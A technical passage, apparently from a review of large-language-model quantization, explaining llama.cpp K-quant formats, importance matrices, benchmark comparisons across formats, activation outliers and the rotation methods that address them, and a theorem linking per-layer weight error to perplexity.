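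ikawrakow (2023), in *QX_4 quantization*, proposed storing the scales themselves in fewer bits. (The username belongs to Iwan Kawrakow, the main developer of the K-quants.) In the proposal, 16 blocks of 8 weights form a super-block. Each block has an 8-bit scale, and one 16-bit number converts all 16 scales to their real size. This takes 5.125 bits per weight instead of 6. Kawrakow also tried super-blocks of 64, 128 and 256 weights and found practically the same perplexity, so the largest size saved storage almost for free. The K-quants, which llama.cpp adopted in June 2023, use 256.

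### Inside Q4_K

According to llama.cpp's *Tensor Encoding Schemes*, Q4_K splits each super-block into eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit minimum. All eight blocks share two 16-bit numbers, one for the scales and one for the minimums.

| Part | Bits |
|---|---:|
| 256 weights × 4 bits | 1,024 |
| 8 scales × 6 bits | 48 |
| 8 minimums × 6 bits | 48 |
| 2 shared numbers × 16 bits | 32 |
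| Total | 1,152 |

In llama.cpp's source code, a super-block takes 144 bytes: 128 for the weights, 12 for the scales and minimums, and 4 for the shared numbers. That is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. With a full 16-bit scale and minimum for each block, the format would take 5 bits per weight.

To restore a weight, the program computes

$$\hat w = d\,s\,q - d_{\min}\,m,$$

where $q$ is the weight's stored integer, from 0 to 15, $s$ and $m$ are the block's scale and minimum, from 0 to 63, and $d$ and $d_{\min}$ are the shared numbers. Suppose $d = 0.0002$, $s = 50$, $d_{\min} = 0.002$ and $m = 40$. The step is then 0.01, the grid starts at −0.08, and the block can hold values from −0.08 to 0.07. A weight of 0.034 lies 11.4 steps above the start, so the program stores 11 and later restores 0.03.

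The other K-quants are variations on this layout. Q5_K uses the same blocks as Q4_K with one more bit per weight. Q2_K, Q3_K and Q6_K use sixteen blocks of 16 weights, and Q3_K and Q6_K have no minimum. Storage ranges from 2.625 bits per weight for Q2_K to 6.5625 for Q6_K.

### Fitting the scale and the minimum

The obvious grid for a block runs from its smallest weight to its largest. Q4_K uses that grid only as a starting point. The program tries 21 step sizes, from one-sixteenth to one-fourteenth of the block's range. For each step size, it rounds the weights to integers $q_i$ and then solves for the scale $a$ and offset $b$ that minimise

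$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(a\,q_i + b - w_i)^2, \qquad \omega_i = r + |w_i|,$$

where $r$ is the root mean square of the weights in the block. It keeps the candidate with the lowest weighted error. The factor $\omega_i$ makes errors in large weights count more: an error in a weight of size $3r$ counts four times as much as the same error in a weight near zero.

Even without this emphasis, the search can reduce the error substantially. The eight weights in the earlier round-to-nearest example range from −0.35 to 0.27. A 16-value grid spanning this range has a step of 0.0413 and gives a total squared error of 0.00156. The best of the 21 candidates has a step of 0.0432 and gives an error of 0.00048, less than a third as much. It restores the largest weight less accurately, as 0.256, but puts grid points closer to most of the others.

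After fitting all eight blocks, the program rounds their scales and minimums to 6 bits. It then rounds the weights again, because the grids have moved slightly.

A K-quant program quantizes each block of weights separately, which makes the procedure fast. Unlike GPTQ, it never changes one weight's target to account for the error in another. Doing so would require data on the layer's inputs, and by default a K-quant program runs no text through the model. On a server with 96 processor cores, Kurt quantized a model of 8 billion weights to 13 formats in 27 to 43 seconds each.

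The evenly spaced grid can be improved on at the same size. Kawrakow later designed a 4.5-bit format with unevenly spaced values and blocks of 16 weights. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, it raised perplexity by 1.77% relative to the original model, compared with 2.9% for the smaller of the two standard Q4_K files.

### The mixes: S, M and L

A file labelled Q4_K_M contains other formats besides Q4_K. The last letter, which stands for small, medium or large, identifies the mix, a set of rules that gives some tensors (the model's individual weight matrices) more bits per weight than others.

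Q4_K_M uses more bits for some of the attention value matrices and some of the final MLP matrices. The attention value matrix produces the information that attention moves between positions, and the final MLP matrix writes the MLP's result into the hidden state. In a model with 32 transformer blocks, Q4_K_M stores both matrices as Q6_K in half of the blocks (the first four, the last four and every third one in between). This raises the average storage above the nominal 4.5 bits per weight. The file sizes in Kurt's comparison work out to about 4.7 bits per weight for Q4_K_S and 4.9 for Q4_K_M.

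A reply in the project's discussion *explanation of the choice behind selective quantization + IQ quant grid* describes these rules as "empirical heuristics" that depend on the layer number and the chosen format. Users can turn the mixes off and store all tensors in one format with the `--pure` option, listed in Debian's manual page for the quantization program.

The August 2023 revision shows how much the rules can matter. *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (ikawrakow, 2023) changed both the mixes and how scales were fitted. On LLaMA-2 7B, the original Q2_K file had a perplexity of 6.82. Storing the value matrix and the last MLP matrix of the first two layers at 5 bits instead of 4 reduced this to 6.67 but made the file slightly larger. A more thorough redesign reduced perplexity to 6.38 and the file size from 2.670 to 2.632 gigabytes.

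The redesigned "Q2_K" file was mostly Q3_K. Kawrakow explained that only the token embeddings and the attention query and key matrices remained at 2 bits. The label stayed the same, so two files called Q2_K can differ substantially depending on when they were made.

The revision lowered the perplexity of Q4_K_S from 6.00 to 5.88. About three quarters of the gain came from giving more bits to the first two layers, and most of the rest came from the new search for scales. The first generation of LLaMA models benefited much less. Rules tuned on one model may therefore work less well on another, even when the architectures are nearly identical.

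Mixes also make very large models usable on a single machine. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a set of quantized copies of Kimi K3, includes one that stores the experts at about 1.5 bits per weight, most attention weights at 4.25 bits and the shared experts at 5.5. The router, which chooses the experts for each token, stays at 32 bits.

### The importance matrix

An importance matrix gives the quantization program some information about each layer's inputs. To make one, the user runs calibration text through the original model, and llama.cpp's tool adds up the squared activations for each input of each layer. Despite the name, the result is one list of numbers per layer, which are the diagonal entries $H_{ii}$ of the matrix that GPTQ uses.

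When the program fits a Q4_K block with an importance matrix, the factor on each error becomes

$$\omega_i = h_i\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w_i^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the average squared activation of input $i$ and $\sigma^2$ is twice the mean square of the weights in the super-block. Errors in weights with strong inputs now count more.

The importance matrix moves the objective only part of the way from weight error to layer output error, because it covers the squared terms of GPTQ's error formula but not the cross terms. It also affects only the position and spacing of the Q4_K grid, and each weight still rounds to the nearest grid point. In the two-weight example from the GPTQ section, both weights would have the same importance and would still round to 0, as they do with round-to-nearest.

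An importance matrix also helps older formats. Kawrakow used one to lower the perplexity of the first LLaMA 7B in Q4_0 from 6.12 to 6.03. On some models, Q4_1 had a higher perplexity than Q4_0 even though it is larger and stores an offset as well as a scale, and the importance matrix fixed this.

Using an importance matrix makes quantization depend on calibration text again. Qwen's documentation recommends text that represents the domain where people will use the model.

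### The project's measurements on Llama 3 8B

Reading a few responses is a poor way to check a quantized model. llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations* describes a bug in the first GPU code for Q2_K. The 7B model's responses to a few prompts looked "perfectly reasonable" despite the bug, and the developer noticed the problem only when larger models produced nonsense.

The project therefore publishes measurements on Wikitext-2. The table gives its results for Llama 3 8B without an importance matrix. The last two columns show the change in the probability of the correct next token, first as an average and then as a root mean square (RMS), which counts increases and decreases alike.

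| Format | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | KL divergence | Mean change (points) | RMS change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.97 | 6.23 | – | – | – |
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 6.23 | 0.001 | −0.02 | 1.2 |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.25 | 0.005 | −0.01 | 2.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 6.41 | 0.031 | −0.60 | 5.5 |
| Q4_0 | 4.34 | 6.70 | 0.072 | −1.59 | 8.4 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.74 | 6.89 | 0.102 | −1.99 | 10.2 |
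| Q2_K | 2.96 | 9.75 | 0.445 | −9.12 | 21.4 |

At higher precision, much of the change in the model's probabilities doesn't show up in perplexity. With Q6_K, perplexity rises by only 0.3%. Probabilities typically change by 2.3 percentage points, but the increases and decreases nearly cancel, so the mean change is close to zero. The quantized model's most probable token differs from the original's at 4% of positions for Q6_K, 8% for Q4_K_M and 29% for Q2_K.

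Some changes are much larger than the averages. With Q4_K_M, the correct token's probability falls by at least 19.6 percentage points at 1% of positions and rises by at least 12.1 at another 1%. According to llama.cpp's guide, this asymmetry is a sign that quantization has made the model worse, since pure noise would produce equally large gains and losses.

The same format can also do more damage to a newer model. The KL divergence for Q4_K_M is 0.013 on LLaMA 2 7B and 0.031 on Llama 3 8B. For Q2_K, it is 0.109 and 0.445.

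An importance matrix helps most at low precision. It lowered the perplexity of Q2_K from 9.75 to 8.65, but that of Q4_K_M only from 6.41 to 6.38. More calibration text did not consistently improve the results. Q2_K still reached 8.68 with 1,000 tokens instead of 10 million. The calibration and test text both came from Wikitext, so these gains may overstate the benefit for other kinds of text.

Two quantized files can have almost the same KL divergence but differ in the mean change in the correct token's probability. Q4_0 and a Q3_K_L file made with an importance matrix have KL divergences of 0.072 and 0.073, but the correct token's probability falls by an average of 1.59 percentage points with Q4_0 and 0.94 with Q3_K_L.

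### Thirteen formats on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Kawrakow defends perplexity partly on practical grounds. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, he argues that common benchmarks are usually less sensitive to quantization errors and take much longer to run, and that KL divergence is closely related to perplexity but less convenient to compute. The argument is sound for tuning a format, when a developer needs to detect small differences quickly, but it doesn't establish that the format with the lower perplexity will do better on a given task.

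Kurt tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by making 13 quantized versions from the same 16-bit file without an importance matrix. Five benchmarks covered mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag), instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). The table shows most of the formats, in order of perplexity on WikiText-2. GSM8K appears twice because the evaluation software scores it in two ways. Lenient scoring extracts the final number from the response, while strict scoring also requires the expected answer format. The average uses the lenient score.

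| Format | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Average of five (%) | GSM8K, lenient (%) | GSM8K, strict (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.96 | 7.32 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 24.6 |
| Q8_0 | 7.95 | 7.33 | 69.4 | 77.5 | 23.5 |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 7.35 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 20.2 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.33 | 7.40 | 69.4 | 78.5 | 19.4 |
| Q5_0 | 5.21 | 7.43 | 69.9 | 79.1 | 37.7 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.21 | 7.43 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 17.1 |
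| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 7.56 | 69.2 | 77.4 | 14.5 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.36 | 7.62 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 17.3 |
| Q4_0 | 4.33 | 7.74 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 19.0 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.02 | 7.81 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 10.5 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.74 | 7.96 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 9.9 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.41 | 8.96 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 22.1 |

Q3_K_S is the worst format by both perplexity and accuracy. Its perplexity is by far the highest, and it loses 9.3 points on lenient GSM8K and 4.2 on MMLU, both well beyond the measurement error.

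Elsewhere the rankings by perplexity and average score differ. Q5_0 has the best average, above the original, although three other quantized files have lower perplexity. Q3_K_L has a higher average than Q4_0 despite its higher perplexity and smaller size. These gaps are small, however. The standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly half a point in each average, and Kurt warns against treating Q5_0's lead over the original as real. Q5_0 and Q5_K_S have identical perplexity and file size but differ by 3.4 points on lenient GSM8K. That difference is harder to dismiss because it is about twice the standard error for two independent tests, but it is still modest evidence in a comparison of so many formats.

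Kurt recommends Q5_0 when quality matters most and Q4_K_S as a balanced default. Both are reasonable choices for this model, but their scores aren't reliably different from those of their closest competitors. Using fewer bits doesn't always make generation faster. On Kurt's server, the original model generated 2.8 tokens per second, Q4_K_M 5.1, and the larger Q5_0 6.7.

The disagreement is much larger in the strict GSM8K scores. Q4_K_M matches the original almost exactly under lenient scoring, but its strict score is 10 points lower than the original's, and Q5_0's is 13 points higher. The standard errors are about one point, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. The quantized models probably found about as many correct answers as the original but wrote them in a different form. Perplexity doesn't predict these changes. Q3_K_S has the worst perplexity of the formats, yet its strict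 score is closer to the original's than Q4_K_M's is.

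## Activation outliers: why a few channels limit low-bit accuracy

GPTQ and the importance matrix both count an error in a weight more heavily when that weight's input is large. In large language models, a few inputs, called activation outliers, are so much larger than the rest that they limit how few bits a format can use. Most of them occur in a handful of channels, where a channel is one position in the vector that flows through the network.

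### The discovery, 2022

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) aimed to run large models with 8-bit weights and activations. Simple rounding worked tolerably on models with 1.3 to 2.7 billion weights but failed on larger ones. A model with 13 billion weights had a perplexity of 12.45 on C4 before rounding and 19.08 after, which was worse than the 8-bit version of a model half its size.

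LLM.int8() examined the hidden states of ten models from three training frameworks. It counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the token positions. As model size increased from 6 to 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-weight model produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six channels. The increase is smooth when plotted against perplexity, though it looks sudden against model size, so 6.7 billion weights is probably not a special threshold.

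The models depend heavily on these channels. Setting the outlier channels (at most seven) to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, whereas zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

### Two ways an outlier causes error

The first kind of damage comes from rounding activations. A signed 4-bit format with levels from −7 to 7 can store the activations (0.7, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2) exactly, because the largest value, 0.7, sets the step between levels to 0.1. If the first value is 7.0 instead, the step becomes 1.0, and the other three values round to zero because each is below 0.5 in size.

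Outliers can reduce accuracy even at eight bits. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, found outliers about 100 times larger than most activations, which left ordinary channels with only two or three of the 256 levels. A separate scale for each channel would solve this. In a simulation on OPT-66B, it gave an average accuracy of 69.4%, against 69.5% for the original model and 32.9% with one scale per token. But fast integer hardware cannot use a different scale for each channel, because a layer's output is a sum over channels and the hardware can apply a scale only after it has computed the whole sum.

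Outliers also matter when the activations stay at 16 bits, because each input multiplies the error in its weight. A weight error of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the squared output error when the input is 1, but adds 1, or 10,000 times as much, when the input is 100.

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) showed how much this matters. They rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128, kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits, and tried three ways of choosing that 1%.

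| Version of OPT-6.7B | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---:|
| Original, 16-bit | 10.86 |
| All weights at 3 bits | 23.54 |
| 1% kept, chosen by activation size | 11.39 |
| 1% kept, chosen by weight size | 22.37 |
| 1% kept at random | 24.23 |

Nearly all the damage came from ordinary-looking weights with large inputs. Weight error doesn't depend on the inputs, so it can't be used to find these weights. It also excludes activation rounding, so a model with 16-bit weights and 4-bit activations has a weight error of zero. Layer output error accounts for the size of the inputs, but it includes activation rounding only if the quantized layer receives rounded inputs during the measurement.

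Weight error is also a poor guide to which layers need more bits. In *Beyond Outliers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 4 bits to some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to the others, for an average of 3. Choosing the 4-bit layers by weight error resulted in a score of 38.7% on ARC-Challenge science questions, compared with 57.8% for the original model. A method based on weight outliers resulted in 41.9%, and one that also considered each matrix's structure and role resulted in 43.2%. Quantization still badly damaged some layers with few weight outliers, so counting outliers is not enough either.

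### Keeping outlier channels at higher precision

LLM.int8() splits each matrix multiplication in two. It multiplies the channels that contain a value above the threshold of 6 by their weights at 16 bits, handles the remaining 99.9% of values at 8 bits, and then adds the two results. For the 13-billion-weight model, this brought perplexity back to 12.45, the same as the original.

The drawback of LLM.int8() is its speed. Xiao and colleagues timed OPT-13B on batches of 256-token texts and measured 153 milliseconds for the 16-bit model and 237 for LLM.int8(). The extra 16-bit path takes more time than the 8-bit arithmetic saves.

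### Rescaling channels

SmoothQuant keeps everything at 8 bits by dividing each activation channel by a factor $s_j$ and multiplying the matching weights by the same factor:

$$Wx = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}x\big), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|x_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_{:,j}|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

Dividing a channel's activations by a factor and multiplying its weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged before rounding. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much of the range moves from the activations into the weights. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a channel whose largest activation is 70 and whose largest weight is 0.7 gets a factor of 10, and both maxima become 7. The program estimates the activation maxima from calibration text and can usually build the division into the preceding layer, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

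On OPT-175B, plain 8-bit rounding reduced average accuracy on seven tasks from 66.9% to 35.5%, close to guessing. SmoothQuant, which uses rescaling, reached 66.8%. However, *DFRot* (2024) points out that rescaling transfers the outliers from the activations to the weights, and that when the outliers are very large, no setting makes both the activations and the weights easy to round.

AWQ uses the same identity in weight-only quantization to protect the weights that multiply large activations. Suppose the program doubles those weights before rounding and halves their inputs. Doubling one weight rarely changes the largest value in its group, so the rounding step usually stays the same size. The rounding error is about as large as before, but halving the input halves the error's effect on the output.

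Doubling the weights of the 1% most important channels lowered OPT-6.7B's 3-bit perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by four gave 12.36, because the enlarged weights determined the quantization step in more groups, so the other weights in those groups were rounded more coarsely. The full method therefore scales each channel by its average activation raised to an exponent between 0 and 1, and chooses the exponent that gives the lowest layer output error. This gave a perplexity of 11.39, as good as keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits.

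### Rotating the space

A rotation, here an orthogonal matrix $Q$, spreads an outlier over many channels and preserves the length of every vector. Because $Q^\top Q = I$, we have $Wx = (WQ^\top)(Qx)$, so a program can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the weights.

Most methods use Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ apart from a common factor. For four channels, one such matrix is

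$$Q = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applied to the activations with the outlier, it gives four values of similar size.

| | Before rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Without rotation | (7.0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2) | (7, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rotated | (3.7, 3.1, 3.7, 3.5) | (3.70, 3.17, 3.70, 3.70) |
| Rotated back | (7.0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2) | (7.14, 0.26, −0.26, 0.26) |

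The step falls from 1.0 to about 0.53, and the squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.045. The outlier is slightly less accurate, but the three small values stay nonzero and have the right signs. The effect grows with the number of channels. With 4,096 channels, a Hadamard matrix turns a single 7.0 into 4,096 values of about 0.11.

Chee and colleagues found that QuIP's random rotations made every rounding method they tested on OPT-30B usable at 2 bits, even round-to-nearest. Later weight-only methods adopted Hadamard matrices because these are faster to apply. One such method is HIGGS, which is behind Malinovskii and colleagues' link between weight error and loss.

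*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to activations by rotating the hidden state throughout the model. A normalization step divides the hidden state by its overall size before each attention layer and MLP. Rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating before or after the step gives the same result, once QuaRot has moved the step's learned channel factors into the next weight matrix. QuaRot then merges most of the rotations into the stored weights. Inside the MLP, a nonlinear function prevents this, so QuaRot applies a fast Hadamard transform there for every token.

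The table compares versions of LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations. QuaRot also uses 4 bits for the attention cache, which stores results for earlier tokens.

| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---:|
| Original, 16-bit | 5.47 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 |
| QuaRot, weights rounded to nearest | 8.37 |
| QuaRot, weights rounded with GPTQ | 6.10 |

Rotation and careful rounding therefore address different parts of the problem. Even with both, average accuracy on six tasks fell from 69.8% to 65.6%.

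The choice of rotation also matters, so removing the outliers is evidently not enough to determine accuracy. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured kurtosis, a statistic that rises with the number and size of extreme values. In many layers of LLaMA-2 7B it exceeded 200, and a random rotation lowered it to about 3, the value for a normal distribution. Yet the accuracy of the 4-bit model varied by up to 13 percentage points across 100 random rotations, and still varied by 6 with random Hadamard matrices.

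SpinQuant learns its main rotations by minimising the whole network's loss on calibration text while keeping the original weights fixed. Its 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B averaged 64.0% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 66.9% for the original model. Local error can still be a useful target for learning rotations. *ConQuR* (2026) reports lower activation error and lower perplexity than with Hadamard matrices or earlier learned rotations.

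### When rotations help and when they hurt

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 200 works and relates how much a transform helps to the number format. Flattening a group of values helps when they share one scale and the quantization grid is evenly spaced. A random Hadamard rotation reduces the ratio of the largest value to the typical one from at most order $\sqrt{d}$ to order $\sqrt{\log d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels.

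Spreading the signal across coordinates before quantization is the opposite of the advice for classical data compression, where a transform should concentrate the signal in a few coordinates. A compressor can assign more bits to those coordinates and fewer to the rest. In a quantization group, every value gets the same number of bits, so concentrating the signal only creates outliers.

Newer 4-bit floating-point formats weaken the case for rotation. Their levels are closer together near zero, so small values lose less precision when a large one sets the scale. Jokar notes that on an idealised floating-point grid, rotation can even increase the output error by destroying a favourable alignment between weights and activations.

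The results also depend on how the format stores its scales. MXFP4 restricts each group's scale to powers of two. Rotating within its groups of 32 helps, but a single fixed rotation across all channels does serious damage, and the survey doesn't explain why. NVFP4 has smaller groups and more precise scales, so there is less for a rotation to fix. *ReQAT* (2026), a method for retraining quantized models, therefore rotates within groups for MXFP4 and omits rotation for NVFP4. *OCGQuant* (2026) argues that an outlier can still dominate its group of 16 in NVFP4, and instead changes which channels share a group.

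Rotating channels in separate blocks, rather than all together, increases error on integer grids. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines an MLP layer with 9,728 channels, which is not a power of two. Rotating them in 19 blocks of 512 spreads each outlier's energy only within its own block. A rotation across the full width spreads it over all the channels and gives a relative 4-bit error of 2.5%, similar to that of other fully rotated inputs.

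Many released models use none of these methods. According to Jokar, the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026 with 4-bit weights rely on group scales, higher precision for sensitive matrices and control during training. However, some developers publish AWQ or SpinQuant versions of their own models.

### Massive activations and super weights

Some outliers occur only at particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports at most four huge values among the roughly 40,000 in a hidden state of LLaMA-2 7B. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2 across the hidden state. These values appeared in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The LLM.int8() criteria identified ten outlier channels in this model, but neither of these two.

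The massive values appear after the second layer and stay almost constant until near the end of the network. Setting the four values to zero at that early layer made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy from 69.0% to 36.8%, while setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. The values have to be large but carry hardly any information about the text, so they work like built-in constants. Later tokens also attend mostly to the tokens that carry these values, a pattern known as an attention sink.

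Yu and colleagues traced these spikes to individual "super weights" in the last matrix of the MLP. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the published super weights to zero in five models. Perplexity rose enormously in all of them, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect, so a weight's size alone doesn't show that it is a super weight.

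Rounding a super weight does much less damage than setting it to zero, and it mainly harms the other weights in its group. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) found this in Llama-2-7B. Quantization raised the model's loss by 0.067, and a single column with a super weight accounted for 0.020 of that. The format reproduced the super weight but introduced small errors in near-zero weights beside it, and a massive activation multiplied those errors. The remedy was to store four columns at 16 bits, which added only 0.00003 bits per weight.

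### Why outliers form, and whether training can avoid them

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use outliers to control the size of the other values in the hidden state. The normalization step divides the hidden state by its root mean square. For (0.7, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2), the root mean square is 0.43, so the second value becomes 0.94. If the first value is 7.0 instead, the root mean square is 3.5 and the second value becomes 0.11. Each channel is also multiplied by a learned factor, which is often tiny for an outlier channel, for example 0.006 when the average is 1. The outlier therefore shrinks the other values but contributes little itself.

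Attention sinks work similarly. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no output from the head would be useful, it can put most of the weight on a token whose contribution is close to zero.

Gates are small learned factors that let the model reduce a signal directly. This idea was tested by training models with 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
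|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 | – | training failed |
| Normalization replaced by a tanh function | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gates in attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gates in attention and after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Suppressing outliers made training worse, but giving the model another way to rescale its signals reduced the outliers and slightly lowered the loss. A model with both kinds of gate lost only 1.2 points of accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations. These results support the explanation that the model uses outliers to rescale its signals, although the differences in loss are small.

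*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also found that, in a 15-billion-weight model, a gate in each attention head cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. The gate has to depend on the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates computed from the current hidden state removed the attention sinks, while fixed gates left both the sinks and massive activations in place.

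Some released models already use such designs. Qiu and colleagues reported activations above 1,000 in Qwen3-235B but a maximum of 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, uses learned constants as attention sinks and also has no massive activations. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS still have a few channels with unusually large values at nearly every token.

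## Does layer error predict model loss? Two results that disagree

Weight error and layer output error each measure a single layer. To judge the whole model, researchers usually start with its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Two papers from 2024 disagree about whether these layer measures predict it. Malinovskii and colleagues proved that small weight errors raise perplexity in proportion to each layer's squared error. Xu and colleagues found that GPTQ always lowered layer output error but sometimes left the model with a higher loss than plain rounding did.

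### Deriving the linearity theorem

Write all of a model's weights as one long list $w$, and let $\phi(w)$ be the model's perplexity. Quantization changes the original weights $w^*$ by $\delta$. If the change is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\phi(w^*+\delta) \approx \phi(w^*) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top K\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of perplexity at the original weights and $K$ is its Hessian. The theorem makes three assumptions:

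1. Perplexity is smooth near the original weights, with three continuous derivatives. The terms missing from the expansion then shrink with the cube of the change.
2. The original weights are a local minimum of perplexity. The gradient $g$ is then zero, and the second term disappears.
3. The Hessian is approximately diagonal, with a single value for each layer. Every weight in layer $l$ has the diagonal entry $z_l/\|W_l\|_F^2$ for some positive constant $z_l$, and all other entries are close to zero.

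Under the third assumption, the remaining term splits into one part per layer:

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top K\,\delta \;\approx\; \sum_l \frac{z_l}{2}\,\frac{\|\hat W_l - W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_F^2} \;=\; \sum_l \alpha_l\, t_l^2, \qquad \alpha_l = \frac{z_l}{2}.$$

The predicted perplexity of the quantized model is therefore

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\hat W) \approx \mathrm{PPL}(W) + \sum_l \alpha_l\, t_l^2.$$

A "layer" here is one weight matrix, so each transformer block contains several. The predicted increase is linear in the squared relative error $t_l^2$, so doubling every weight change would quadruple it. The constant $\alpha_l$ depends on the model but not on the quantization method.

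### How realistic the assumptions are

A trained model is rarely at an exact minimum. *VisionMX* (2026), which applies the same expansion to vision models, notes that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a zero gradient. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) adds that a model that has converged on its pretraining data may not have converged on the calibration text, because the two differ.

This may not matter much in practice. If the rounding errors average out to zero, so does the gradient term, and the theorem holds without the second assumption. *C-PTQ* (2026) kept the gradient term when quantizing models that handle both images and text, and found a negligible benefit. The term matters more inside GPTQ, which shifts the remaining weights to compensate for earlier rounding. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) found that the gradient at the shifted weights is not negligible.

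The third assumption is stronger because it requires that weights don't interact, within or between layers, and that all weights in a layer matter equally. Malinovskii and colleagues checked it on OPT-125M. The full Hessian is too large to compute, so they used samples of 768 to 1,800 weights. Some samples came from a single row and others from all 72 matrices. The diagonal stood out clearly in every plot.

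That is limited evidence for a model with about 85 million weights in those matrices. The entries along a clear diagonal can also be unequal, and activation outliers suggest that they are. In the AWQ experiment on OPT-6.7B, keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits removed about 1% of the weight error but 96% of the increase in perplexity. The errors in that 3-bit model were too large for the theorem to apply, but weights that receive stronger inputs matter more at any precision.

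The formula can still hold when the weights matter unequally. Suppose the rounding errors in a layer with $n_l$ weights are independent, average to zero and have the same variance. The interactions within the layer then cancel on average, and the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\,\delta_l^\top K_l\,\delta_l\big] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_l)}{2\,n_l}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_l\|^2,$$

where $K_l$ is the part of the Hessian for that layer. Only the average diagonal entry and the total squared error remain. The prediction therefore works for errors with no preferred direction, even if some weights matter far more than others. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ shape the errors so that they do less harm, and a constant fitted to random errors would overestimate the damage from them.

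### Two layers with the same total error

The constants $\alpha_l$ can differ widely between layers. Suppose a model has two layers of equal size, with constants 2 and 20.

| Choice | Error in layer 1 | Error in layer 2 | Total error | Predicted rise in perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal errors | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.22 |
| Most error in layer 1 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| One bit moved to layer 2 | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | 0.13 |

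With equal errors, the increase is 2 × 0.010 + 20 × 0.010 = 0.22. Shifting most of the error to the less sensitive layer reduces the increase to 0.058, even though the total error is the same.

The last row starts from equal errors and moves one bit per weight from layer 1 to layer 2. Each bit changes the squared error by a factor of about four. The total error more than doubles, but the predicted increase in perplexity falls by about 40%. An unweighted sum of layer errors can therefore be lower for the worse model even when the theorem holds exactly.

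### HIGGS and the test on Llama 3.1 8B

To find the constants, Malinovskii and colleagues add random noise of a known relative size $t_j$ to one layer, leave the others unchanged and measure the increase in perplexity, $\Delta_{l,j}$. They repeat this at 15 noise levels and fit a straight line through zero, whose slope is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{\sum_j t_j^2\,\Delta_{l,j}}{\sum_j t_j^4}.$$

The constants therefore come from measurements of the whole model, and fitting them takes many runs.

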